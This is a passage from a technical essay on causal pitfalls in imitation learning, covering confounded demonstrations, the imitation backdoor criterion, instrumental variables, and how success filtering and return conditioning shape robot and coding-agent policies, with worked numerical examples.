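- It can find the situations in which the masks disagree most about what to do, and ask the expert.

On the hill and hopping tasks, running the policies identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Querying the expert also helped on these two tasks, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert to label the states the clone reaches. In the Atari games, only running the policies worked. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

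Besides recordings, one approach needs a reward signal and a safe place to practise, and the other needs an expert who is still available. De Haan and colleagues tried using only recordings of the hill task, applying a conditional independence test to find which inputs caused the expert's action. Two of the three inputs were real causes, and the third, the previous action, was irrelevant. The three carried 0.38, 0.71 and 0.65 bits of information about the expert's action, but only 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits once the previous state and action were known, so the test would have identified none of them as a cause.

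The test failed because the car's position and speed follow exactly from its previous position, speed and action. Once the past is fixed, position and speed can't vary, which breaks the faithfulness assumption. De Haan and colleagues note that a goal that stays constant throughout a task breaks it for the same reason.

### The imitation backdoor criterion

An engineer who knows the causal graph can choose the policy's inputs without running an experiment. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a rule for choosing safe inputs, the imitation backdoor criterion. Let x be the action, y the outcome and Z a set of recorded variables that x doesn't affect. The engineer deletes every arrow leaving x and checks whether Z d-separates x from y in the remaining graph. If it does, any dependence between x and y given Z comes from x's effect on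 y, and a clone that copies P(x|z) performs as well as the expert.

The reason takes one line. The clone's outcomes have the distribution

Σ_z P(z) Σ_x P(x|z) P(y|x,z) = P(y).

P(z) is the same for clone and expert because the action doesn't affect Z, and P(x|z) is the same because the clone copies it. The criterion ensures that the last factor, P(y|x,z), is also the same when the clone chooses the action. The product of the three factors is then the expert's joint distribution, and summing it over x and z gives the expert's distribution of outcomes.

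In the button example, the path from action to signal to success stays open, and no recorded variable can close it, so the criterion fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that when it fails, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert based on the graph alone.

In the following example, the criterion holds until the clone is given an extra input. A driver brakes exactly when the car ahead shows its brake light, which happens half the time. The road is icy half the time, independently of the light, and the driver doesn't notice the ice. Braking on ice causes a skid, and skidding is the only outcome that matters. A car in the left lane brakes if the light is on or the road is icy. The recordings show the car in the left lane, but neither the light nor the ice.

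With no inputs at all, the criterion holds. The only path between braking and skidding that remains after deleting the action's arrows is

brake ← light → left-hand car ← ice → skid,

and the left-hand car is a collider that closes it. A clone that brakes at random half of the time skids on a quarter of occasions, just as the driver does.

Giving the clone the left-hand car's braking as an input opens this path. The left-hand car brakes three quarters of the time, and the driver brakes in two thirds of those cases and in none of the others. The clone learns these frequencies. On ice the left-hand car always brakes, so the clone brakes with probability 2/3 and skids on 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of all occasions. Compared with the clone without inputs, it predicts the driver better and still brakes half the time overall, but it brakes more often on ice and less often on dry roads.

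Zhang and colleagues tested a similar highway example, with weather in place of ice, on data adapted from drone recordings. The total absolute difference between the clone's distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.0018 for a clone that saw only the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also saw the car on the left.

An engineer needs to test only one set of inputs. According to *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), if any set satisfies the criterion, so does the set of all permitted inputs that directly or indirectly cause the action or the outcome. The left-hand car causes neither, so this set excludes it.

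### Several actions in a row

Most tasks involve many actions, and an early mistake changes what the clone sees later. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences of actions. They work backwards from the last action, checking each one in a graph where the clone's rules have already replaced the expert's for all later actions.

A clone can make up for an early action it can't imitate by basing a later action on information the expert didn't use. Suppose a barista hears an order for tea or coffee, takes the matching cup, and fills it with the drink that suits the cup. A written ticket arrives after the barista has taken the cup, and the customer is satisfied if the drink matches the ticket. A clone that can't hear has to pick a cup at random. If it then copies the barista's habit of looking at the cup, it serves the wrong drink half of the time. If it reads the ticket instead, it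 always serves the right drink, whichever cup it picked. The barista never looked at the ticket, so a clone sometimes does better when it isn't limited to the inputs that the expert used.

Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four small graphs. In the three graphs where imitation was possible, their method came within about 0.05% of the expert's average outcome. Using every recorded variable, or only those the expert had used, gave average errors of up to 0.27%. An ineligible input therefore does little damage in a typical random model. It can ruin a clone, as in the worked examples, but those have much larger errors because they are built to make the wrong inputs as harmful as possible.

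### When no safe set of inputs exists

Sometimes the recordings contain a variable through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this variable a surrogate. A policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution also reproduces the distribution of outcomes, even if no set of inputs satisfies the criterion.

For example, suppose that the action affects safety only through the distance to the car ahead, and that once the distance is known, safety has no other link to the action. The expert keeps a proper distance 70% of the time. If braking would give a proper distance 90% of the time and not braking would give it 40% of the time, the clone should brake with a probability p that solves

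0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.7,

which gives p = 0.6. This may differ from how often the expert braked. The catch is that 90% and 40% are effects of interventions, and the engineer has to be able to work them out from recordings. Some graphs permit this and many don't.

### Newer evidence from simulated mazes

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the criterion to much longer tasks, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" or a humanoid walks through a maze for up to 2,000 steps. The ant expert knows which way its body is facing. The clone instead has a compass, and wind disturbs the compass and pushes the ant. The compass is a collider between the ant's orientation and the wind, so the criterion excludes it. Earth tremors similarly disturb the humanoid's vibration sensor.

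They trained each algorithm twice, once with all the recorded inputs and once with only the inputs the criterion allows, then tested both versions after the wind or tremors changed. The table shows success rates for behavioural cloning and for IQ-Learn, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and also practises in the maze.

| | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, allowed inputs | IQ-Learn, all inputs | IQ-Learn, allowed inputs |
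|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 0% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

Removing one sensor took the ant from total failure to near-expert performance. The humanoid benefited less. Even the expert seldom succeeded in the humanoid's large maze, so there was little to learn from the demonstrations there.

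The failures appeared only when conditions changed. While the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the algorithms that practised in the maze did about as well with the compass as without it, and sometimes better. The backdoor criterion's guarantee concerns performance under unchanged conditions, where the compass did no visible harm. So the experiment mostly demonstrates the danger of relying on a correlate that shifts, which is closer to the dashboard lamp example than to the icy road one.

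It also shows a limit to practice as a remedy. In the 2019 experiments, GAIL, an algorithm that compares its own practice runs with the demonstrations, learned to hop about equally well with and without the misleading input. A learner can find out through practice that a dashboard lamp is misleading because its own actions affect the lamp, but it can't find out that the compass is unreliable by practising in the old wind.

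Excluding an input can make a policy less successful. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance to the compass to 15% of its full strength, GAIL reached the end of the medium maze 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. In the large maze, however, the best result with the compass was 21.2%, compared with 51.8% without it.

These results show that widely used algorithms still have the weakness de Haan and colleagues described. We can't tell from them how common it is in the robots companies now build, because the mazes contain a misleading sensor by design, and Tagor and colleagues leave newer types of policy, such as diffusion policies and action-chunking transformers, to future work.

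Their method also depends on knowing the causal graph, and a missing arrow can make it choose the wrong inputs. They assume that hidden influences fade within a few steps (ten for the ant and two for the humanoid), which cuts the time needed to choose the inputs from about four hours to a few seconds. Tagor and colleagues say that persistent hidden goals would violate this assumption. A driver's destination is one such goal, since it lasts for the whole journey.

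### Noise that outlasts a single action

Another correction applies when the hidden variable is a disturbance rather than useful information. Suppose a pilot is trying to hold a drone over a fixed point, and the recordings contain its displacement from that point and its next movement. The pilot's rule is to move back by the full displacement. A gust of wind lasts for two steps, so it first pushes the drone away and then also affects the next movement. In a simplified version,

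s = z + u and a = −s + u,

where z is the displacement before the gust, u is the gust, s is the current displacement and a is the recorded movement. Let z and u be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

A clone that predicts a from s learns the slope cov(a, s)/var(s) = (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. It corrects only half of the displacement, because in the recordings the gusts that displaced the drone were still pushing it the same way while the pilot corrected.

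The earlier displacement z can be used to recover the pilot's rule. It was measured before the gust started, so it is unrelated to the gust, and it affects the movement a only through the current displacement s. Any relation between z and a must therefore come from the pilot's rule. The slope is cov(a, z)/cov(s, z) = −1/1 = −1, which matches the pilot's rule. A variable used this way is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. It has to predict the current state, affect the action only through that state, and be independent of the hidden disturbance.

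Swamy and colleagues introduced this approach to imitation learning in 2022, with the state one step earlier as the instrument. That works if each disturbance affects only two successive actions. If it lasts longer, the previous state is already contaminated. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, let the disturbance last for an unknown number of steps and search backwards for a state that predates it:

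1. Take a candidate earlier state, starting with the most recent.
2. Fit a rule for the action such that the errors average zero at every value of the candidate.
3. Test whether the errors are independent of the candidate in every other respect too, such as their spread. If they are, accept the candidate. Otherwise, go back one step and repeat.

If the candidate instrument is valid, the fitted rule is the expert's rule and the errors are pure noise, independent of the candidate, so the candidate passes the test. If it is invalid, the fitted rule is wrong and the errors usually still depend on the candidate. The exception is when all effects are linear and all noise is Gaussian. Errors uncorrelated with the candidate are then automatically independent of it, so every candidate passes.

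With an instrument, the method can learn the policy in two ways. If a simulator is available, it trains an ordinary, biased clone and runs it forward from the earlier state to generate a new current state unaffected by the original disturbance. It then learns to predict the recorded action from this new state. Without a simulator, it trains the policy against a second network trained to detect any error predictable from the instrument.

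Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, with 10 to 50 demonstrations and disturbances lasting three to seven steps. With enough demonstrations, the method picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time for each of seven noise distributions, and about 90% of the time for the walking robots. The resulting policies outperformed behavioural cloning and both algorithms from Swamy and colleagues, most clearly with few demonstrations.

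They also did better when there was no confounding. An instrument has nothing to correct in that case, so some of the advantage probably comes from another part of the training procedure.

Instruments can't replace missing information. In the button example, the hidden signal makes the expert's action right, so treating it as noise would leave a policy that presses at random. The method also needs states from before the disturbance began. If a hidden intention lasts for the whole recording, it has already influenced every earlier state, and no valid instrument is left.

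### What the corrections assume about selection

None of these methods includes a selection variable. They assume the recordings are a fair sample of what the expert did, so their guarantees can fail if the recordings have been filtered. Suppose someone deletes every clip with a skid from the icy-road recordings. In the remaining clips, the driver never skids and brakes a third of the time. A clone that brakes at random a third of the time skids on 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of occasions, which is less often than the driver really did (1/4) but more often than in the filtered data (0).

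Filtering the recordings can also make an instrument invalid. Suppose the operator keeps only the moments when the drone is close to its target. A moment that follows a large displacement is then kept only if a gust happened to blow the drone back. In the remaining recordings, the earlier displacement is therefore related to the gust, although the two were independent before filtering.

Adjusting for a selection variable as if it were a confounder does not fix this, and it can create a new error. Suppose drivers brake half the time, regardless of the gap to the car ahead. An editor passes 20% of clips with a small gap and no braking, and 80% of all others. If the archive contains only the clips that passed, every clip has the same grade from the editor, so adjusting for the grade changes nothing.

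If the archive contains every clip along with its grade, an analyst who ignores the grade gets the right answer, which is that braking doesn't depend on the gap. An analyst who takes the grade for a confounder will compare clips within each grade and average the results:

| | Braking among passes | Braking among fails | Average, with 65% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Large gap | 50% | 50% | 50% |

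The adjustment has invented a tendency to brake more at small gaps.

The backdoor criterion guards against this mistake if the graph is right, because it excludes any input that the action affects. For recorded goals, the test is whether the label existed before the action. A destination that the driver announced at the start can be an input, but a label that an annotator added after watching where the car went is an effect of the driving, like the lamp on the dashboard. Such a label predicts the recorded actions very well, but it isn't available to the clone when it acts.

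## What selected demonstrations teach a policy

Engineers often filter demonstrations, keeping only the recordings in which the demonstrator succeeded, and train a clone on those. This is selection by the collector, like the editor's deletions in the braking example, but here the engineers hope that the clone will outperform the demonstrators. It often does, though it can also do worse, because outcomes depend on luck and circumstances as well as actions, and filtering on outcomes selects for all three.

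### How keeping successes improves a clone

Suppose demonstrators take two actions equally often, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 30%. Out of 100 recordings, 45 succeed, 30 with the better action and 15 with the worse one. A clone trained on these 45 takes the better action two thirds of the time, so it succeeds 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, keeping only the successful recordings weights how often each action appears by its chance of success.

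Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an exact copy of the successful behaviour never has a lower success rate than the original behaviour. The improvement depends on how much the actions' success rates differ, which Russo measures by dividing their standard deviation by their mean and squaring the result. In the example, the rates lie 15 points either side of 45%, so the measure is (15/45)² = 1/9, and the success rate rises by a ninth, from 45% to 50%. In tasks with several steps, the relative improvement from any state is at least as large as the measure for that state.

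Keeping only successful demonstrations changes the clone little when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and filtering raises the clone's success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Rare actions also remain rare after filtering, even when they work much better. If one demonstrator in 100 uses a method that always works, and the others succeed half of the time, the clone will use that method only about 2% of the time.

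Engineers can repeat the process by letting the clone act, keeping its successes and training again. In the 60/30 example, the odds in favour of the better action double each round, so after seven rounds the clone takes it more than 99% of the time. With the two nearly equal actions, reaching that level would take about 230 rounds. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that for a broad class of decision problems, repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. But each round requires new recordings, which an engineer with only an archive of demonstrations can't collect.

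Russo's guarantee also requires the clone to observe whatever the demonstrators were reacting to. Suppose the weather is fine for half of all trips and snowy for the rest. Drivers take a mountain road in fine weather and a valley road in snow, but the clone can't observe the weather. In fine weather, a car on either road arrives on time 90% of the time. In snow, it arrives on time 50% of the time by the valley road and never by the mountain road. A clone trained on all the trips picks a road at random and is on time 57.5% of the time. Among the punctual trips, 64% used the mountain road, because drivers took it only in fine weather. A clone trained on just those trips is on time only 54% of the time, so filtering has made the confounding worse.

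### When the filter selects luck

Suppose half of 1,000 demonstrations take a safe action that always gives a reward of 1, and half take a risky action that gives 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. An engineer keeps only the demonstrations with a reward of 3. There are about 50 of these, all of them risky. A policy cloned from them always takes the risky action and averages a reward of 0.3, while the safe action would have given it 1.

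This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem. If success means a payoff of 3, the clone succeeds 10% of the time and the demonstrators only 5%. The trouble is that the engineer wanted a high average payoff and filtered for something else. Other filters do better on the same recordings:

| Recordings kept | Number kept | Clone takes the safe action | Clone's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 0.65 |
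| Each with probability payoff/3 | about 217 | 77% | 0.84 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | about 550 | 91% | 0.94 |
| Payoff of 3 | about 50 | 0% | 0.30 |

The second row uses Russo's method of turning payoffs into successes and failures without changing the objective, so the guarantee applies to the average payoff. The third row has no such guarantee but does better here because a threshold of 1 separates the two actions more sharply. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options, where one reliably pays about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold helps up to a point, after which the filter favours the volatile options and the clone does worse than with no filter.

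### Filtered recordings misstate the environment

In the recordings with a payoff of 3, the gamble wins every time. More generally, if success depends on the future only through the next state, the transitions in successful recordings follow

P(s′|s,a,success) = P(s′|s,a) · P(success|s′) / P(success|s,a).

States that tend to lead to success are therefore more common after an action in the filtered data than they are in reality.

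For example, suppose a robot's grip slips in 10% of attempts, whatever the operator does. Every attempt without a slip succeeds, and the operator recovers from one in five slips. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 succeed without a slip and 20 succeed after one, so slips appear in only about 2% of the 920 successful recordings. A simulator built from these recordings would make the grip far too reliable. A clone trained on them would face slips in 10% of its own attempts, with only 20 examples of how to respond. As Russo puts it, the clone can't re-create the luck by imitating the actions. The problem does not arise when every action has only one possible result, as when a language model adds a token to the end of its text.

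The robot example also shows that ordinary selection on an outcome can fail the next-state test. For the same state and action, the chance of a slip is 10% across all attempts but 2% among successful ones. The graph from Qiu and colleagues avoids this problem because its subgoals depend on the current state and action, not on the action's random outcome.

Levine finds the same problem in planning as inference. In an environment with chance, conditioning on success at every step changes the transitions as well as the actions. The value of an action becomes

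Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Because of the exponential, one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

The gamble shows how large the effect can be. Levine's rewards can't be positive, so we subtract 3 from every payoff. The safe action is then worth −2, and the risky one log(0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻³) ≈ −1.93. The policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q, so it gambles 52% of the time. In a world without chance, multiplying all rewards by ten would bring the policy closer to the best action, but here it moves the policy further away, making it gamble almost every time.

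Levine's solution is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that inference can change the policy but the transitions and starting states keep their true probabilities. The value of an action becomes r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], where the second term is an ordinary average over next states. The gamble is now worth −2.7, so the policy takes the safe action 67% of the time, or 99.9% if the rewards are ten times as large. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a target distribution within a restricted family. Here the target is the behaviour conditioned on success, and the family contains only the distributions the agent could produce through its own actions.

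### Asking for a high return

An engineer can make use of poor recordings by labelling every recording with its return, the total reward collected, and training a policy to predict the action from both the state and the return. When using the policy, the engineer sets the return input to a high value. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. In 2022, two papers showed why this method can fail when chance affects the outcome.

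Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that, with unlimited data, such a policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the smallest probability, from any starting state, that the demonstrators achieve the requested return. Without chance, ε is zero, and the policy is optimal if the engineer asks for the best possible return and the demonstrators sometimes achieve it. With chance, requests for rare returns are risky, because a small α can make even a small ε matter.

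In one of their examples, no choice of return solves the problem. With ε set to 0.1, a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad action 10%, but demonstrators take the good action in only 10% of cases and the bad one in the rest, so each accounts for nine successes in every 100 recordings. A policy conditioned on success picks between them at random and succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. The conditioned policy still does much better than the demonstrators, who succeed 18% of the time. The 2022 result is therefore consistent with Russo's guarantee of improvement, which does not extend to finding the best policy.

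Return-conditioned policies can also fail when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose some travellers go from home to a station and always take the wrong train, while others go from a hotel to the same station and take the right one. No recording shows a successful journey from home, so the policy has nothing to copy there. Methods based on dynamic programming, which work out the value of each state from the states that can follow it, can combine the trip from home with the right train. In benchmark tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, these methods did better than return-conditioned policies on most datasets, most clearly in mazes where success required joining pieces of different recordings. Return-conditioned policies did better on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations.

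*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task with three actions that are equally common in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time, but its average return is −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Their main theorem is that, with unlimited data, such a policy can reliably achieve a goal exactly when conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. This is nearly the same independence that the next-state test checks for. A subgoal that passes the test at every step is safe to ask for, whether it is a cause or an effect of the actions, but a payoff that depended on luck is not.

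Paster and colleagues built a method called ESPER on this result. It groups recordings so that knowing a recording's group does not help a second network predict the next state. It then labels every recording with its group's average return. In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, the safe recordings would be labelled 1 and the risky ones 0.3, so asking for 1 would produce the safe action. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, while the Decision Transformer scored 0.80. At the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57.

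Later work has not removed these limits from the basic method, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists them. Asking the policy for a return well above the best one in the dataset doesn't help either. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance then drops sharply.

### Missing recoveries

Robot demonstrations contain few mistakes even before anyone filters them, because skilled operators make few and often restart after a bad one. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes showed the robot returning to an earlier, familiar position after something went wrong. A policy trained to imitate the operators makes more mistakes than they did, and each mistake can take it further from anything in its training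 data.

Hu and colleagues collected the missing behaviour deliberately. A person watches the clone and takes over when it is about to fail. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, and the episode ends there. Moving back makes no progress and may undo some, so a filter that kept only efficient behaviour would delete it. But it teaches the clone to try again, and returning to a familiar position is often easier than completing that part of the task.

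With five hours of data, their robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of ordinary expert demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and networks, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the recoveries. On the same robot, however, the method matched the performance of ordinary demonstrations with at most half as much data.

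In a more extreme example from *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a robot policy trained on smooth, repetitive, program-generated movements never succeeded at its simulated tasks. Adding noise to the movements, which put the robot in a wider range of situations, raised the success rate to 81%. Removing idle frames then raised it to 89%, and finally dropping 10 of the 120 recordings because they suited the underlying model poorly raised it to 95%. Filtering can therefore still help once the data cover enough situations.

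People can also demonstrate recoveries without a robot. *EgoRecovery* (2026) used first-person recordings of people correcting staged failures, which gave more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating a robot remotely. Adding these recordings improved a real robot's recoveries more than adding recordings of people succeeding.

### Adding failures back

Failed recordings also contain useful information, but a policy that simply copies them will learn to fail. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) tests a way to avoid this on a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube, using 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations. The method gives each recording a small learned vector that adjusts the network's attention, which is how much weight it puts on different parts of its input. Training pushes the attention patterns of successes and failures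 apart. When the robot acts, it uses the vector of the successful recording whose opening image looks most like the current scene.

They also ranked the failures by how much the network's attention changed when they replaced a failure's vector with those of the successes. A small change suggests that the failure was a near miss. The table compares their method with ACT, the standard imitation method they built on.

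| Training data | ACT | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Successes and all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| Successes and 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Successes and the 10 failures closest to success | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Successes and 10 failures from the middle of the ranking | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Successes and the 10 failures furthest from success | 70.4% | 71.8% |

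Adding every failure to ACT's training data barely changed its performance, which is surprising because half of the data then showed a robot failing. With the new method, the failures helped unless they were very unlike the successes. The standard deviations across five training runs ranged from 2 to 7 points, so differences of one or two points mean little. The difference in results between using the failures most like the successes and those least like them is more convincing, though it comes from a single simple task.

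*Learning from Failure* (2026) describes a robot that corrects its failed attempts by comparing them with similar successes. Near misses were again the most useful, providing most of the usable corrections. Attempts that went further wrong often had no comparable success to learn from. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) is stricter. It uses failed attempts only to diagnose what went wrong, and the robot copies only a teacher's approved corrections.

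### Language-model agents trained on successful runs

Language-model agents carry out tasks such as fixing software by running commands and reading the output. Their developers rely heavily on success filters. A stronger model attempts many tasks, automatic tests check the results, and a weaker model learns to imitate the runs that passed. According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines for coding agents discard failed runs. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the stronger model attempted 53,000 tasks with three sets of tools, and the developers trained the weaker model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

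Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the filter contributes. They drew 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures from a public collection of about 25,000 coding runs, 61% of which had failed. A separate model judged each step of the failed runs. In one version of the training, the agent saw the harmful steps in the history but was not trained to imitate them, so it could learn how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it.

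| Training runs | Software problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, without imitating harmful steps in the failures | 32.2% |

Training on failed runs alone produced nine tenths of the improvement that training on successful runs did. Most of what the agent learned therefore had little to do with whether a run succeeded. Presumably it learned how to use the tools and find its way around the code. The filter itself added a few percentage points. This makes sense if most steps in failed runs are sound, and the judging model marked only 7.1% of them as harmful, compared with 4.1% in successful runs.

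However, in a sample of 444 steps that people had labelled, the judging model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. These errors may explain why the result fell to 29.4% when Slinko and colleagues also excluded the marked steps in successful runs.

A success filter also changes the mix of tasks. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the stronger model solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, then 80% of the successful runs will be on easy tasks. Hard tasks also lead to both longer runs and more failures, so failed runs can be longer even when stopping sooner wouldn't help. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. On tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, however, the successful runs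 were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6. The agents that took more steps may simply have been better, but a developer who preferred short runs would probably discard useful work.

The filter can also keep correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning. To reduce this, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four attempts at each question and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed. This removes some lucky guesses, but probably also some hard questions that the model solved properly only once.

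*WEFT* (2026) reduces the work lost when a run fails by building each task from smaller tasks with their own checks. When a check fails, the system restores the earlier state and repeats only that part. This also deletes the failed attempt from the history, so the finished recording shows an agent that never had to recover from a failed attempt.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps failed runs by changing their goals. A run that failed at one task is often a correct demonstration of another, so a language model identifies what the run achieved and writes a matching instruction. Human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. But a correctly labelled run may still have succeeded by luck. If an agent looking for one flight found a different one only because the website listed it first that day, a policy cloned from the relabelled run would learn that the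 same clicks lead to that flight.

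## How a wrong causal model fails on a new task

Qiu and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong causal structure can make imitation worse. An example small enough to work out by hand shows when this happens to a policy that is asked for something the recordings don't show. The results are calculated from invented probabilities.

### Three policies asked for the left exit

A motorway has two lanes, each leading to its own exit. A car starts in the left lane with probability 0.6. In either lane, the driver stays with probability 0.8 and changes lane with probability 0.2. The car then takes the exit its final lane leads to.

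| Start | Action | Exit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | Stay | Left | 0.48 |
| Left lane | Change | Right | 0.12 |
| Right lane | Stay | Right | 0.32 |
| Right lane | Change | Left | 0.08 |

Lane and action are independent in the full data, but among cars that took the left exit, each determines the other. The exit is a common effect of lane and action, so this is the selection graph in its simplest form.

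An engineer wants a policy that takes the left exit. The simplest policy ignores goals and copies how often drivers stay. It succeeds whenever a driver would have taken the left exit anyway, which is 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of the time.

Another candidate policy strictly follows the confounder graph, in which the exit is the hidden cause of both lane and action. Nothing else causes the action in this graph, so once the exit is known, the lane gives no further information about the action. Of the cars that took the left exit, 0.48/0.56 = 0.857 had stayed in lane, so the policy stays with probability 0.857 whichever lane the car is in. It succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.857 + 0.4 × 0.143, or about 57%.

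The third candidate uses both the lane and the goal. Every recorded car that took the left exit stayed in its lane if it started in the left lane and changed lanes if it started in the right. The candidate copies these cars, so it reaches the left exit every time.

Now suppose that in the new task every car starts on the right:

| Policy | Chance of staying | Success, original starts | Success, all starting on the right |
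|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the goal | 0.8 in both lanes | 56% | 20% |
| Strict confounder model | 0.857 in both lanes | 57% | 14% |
| Uses lane and goal | 1 on the left, 0 on the right | 100% | 100% |

The confounder model now does worse than the policy that ignores the goal. Most cars that took the left exit were already on the left, so the model associates that exit with staying in lane. When the goal is the left exit, the model stays in lane more often, which is a mistake for a car on the right because it needs to move left.

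Better estimates would not solve this, because a policy that stays with the same probability q in both lanes reaches the left exit with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is at most 60%. It achieves that maximum only by always staying, and then it always misses the exit when it starts in the right lane.

However, few engineers would build a policy without giving it the car's lane as input. Qiu and colleagues give their own policy both the state and the subgoal, and note that other methods do the same. The strict confounder model therefore represents the methods they compete with poorly, and its failure here is not evidence against them.

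### Why an intermediate leaves no choice

In the intermediate graph, the lane sets some variable m, such as what the driver perceives, and m sets the action. If the lane fixes m, every driver who starts on the left has the same m. But some of these drivers took the left exit and others took the right, so m can't represent the choice between exits, and the difference has to be modelled as chance.

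Setting m directly doesn't help either. Drivers stay with probability 0.8 whether m stands for "left lane" or "right lane", so the engineer gets the policy that ignores goals, with its success rates of 56% and 20%.

The engineer could instead let m vary among drivers in the same lane and use it to represent the exit. The action would then depend on the exit alone, as in the strict confounder model, and the policy would again stay with probability 0.857 in both lanes.

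### How a richer hidden variable conceals the error

The confounder model also fits the recordings badly when its hidden factor has only two values. It treats lane and action as independent for each exit, so it predicts that some cars will stay in the left lane and leave by the right exit. Impossible trips like this make up about 31% of its predictions, and an engineer who compared the predictions with the recordings would notice the mismatch.

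A hidden variable with more values removes this warning. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, prove that for any set of two-valued variables with a joint probability distribution, some hidden variable makes them all independent of each other once its value is known. Their construction gives the hidden variable one value for each combination of the other variables' values. For lane and action, the four values are "left and stay", "left and change", "right and stay" and "right and change". Each value fixes both the lane and the action, so no dependence remains. The confounder model can then reproduce the table of trips exactly, although nothing in the example causes both lane and action. Suppes and Zanotti say that a variable this artificial has little scientific interest.

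The better fit doesn't make the model right about new tasks. Among trips to the left exit, the hidden variable is "left and stay" with probability 0.857 and "right and change" otherwise. According to the confounder graph, moving every car to the right lane doesn't affect the hidden variable. If the engineer draws its value from these probabilities and has the policy act on it, the policy still succeeds only 14% of the time.

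The engineer could instead work out the hidden variable from each car's lane. A car on the right that should leave on the left must be a case of "right and change", so the policy changes lane and succeeds. The graph is still wrong, but the policy now uses both lane and goal, so good results on this task would not show that the graph was right.

### Why success with familiar goals cannot settle the direction of the arrow

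For the selection graph, the policy comes from weighting the base behaviour by the chance that each action leads to the goal. From the right lane, staying gets 0.8 × 0 = 0 and changing gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing by the total, 0.2, gives a policy that always changes. The same calculation for the left lane gives a policy that always stays. (The outcomes here are certain, so the preference for gambles that Levine identifies doesn't arise.)

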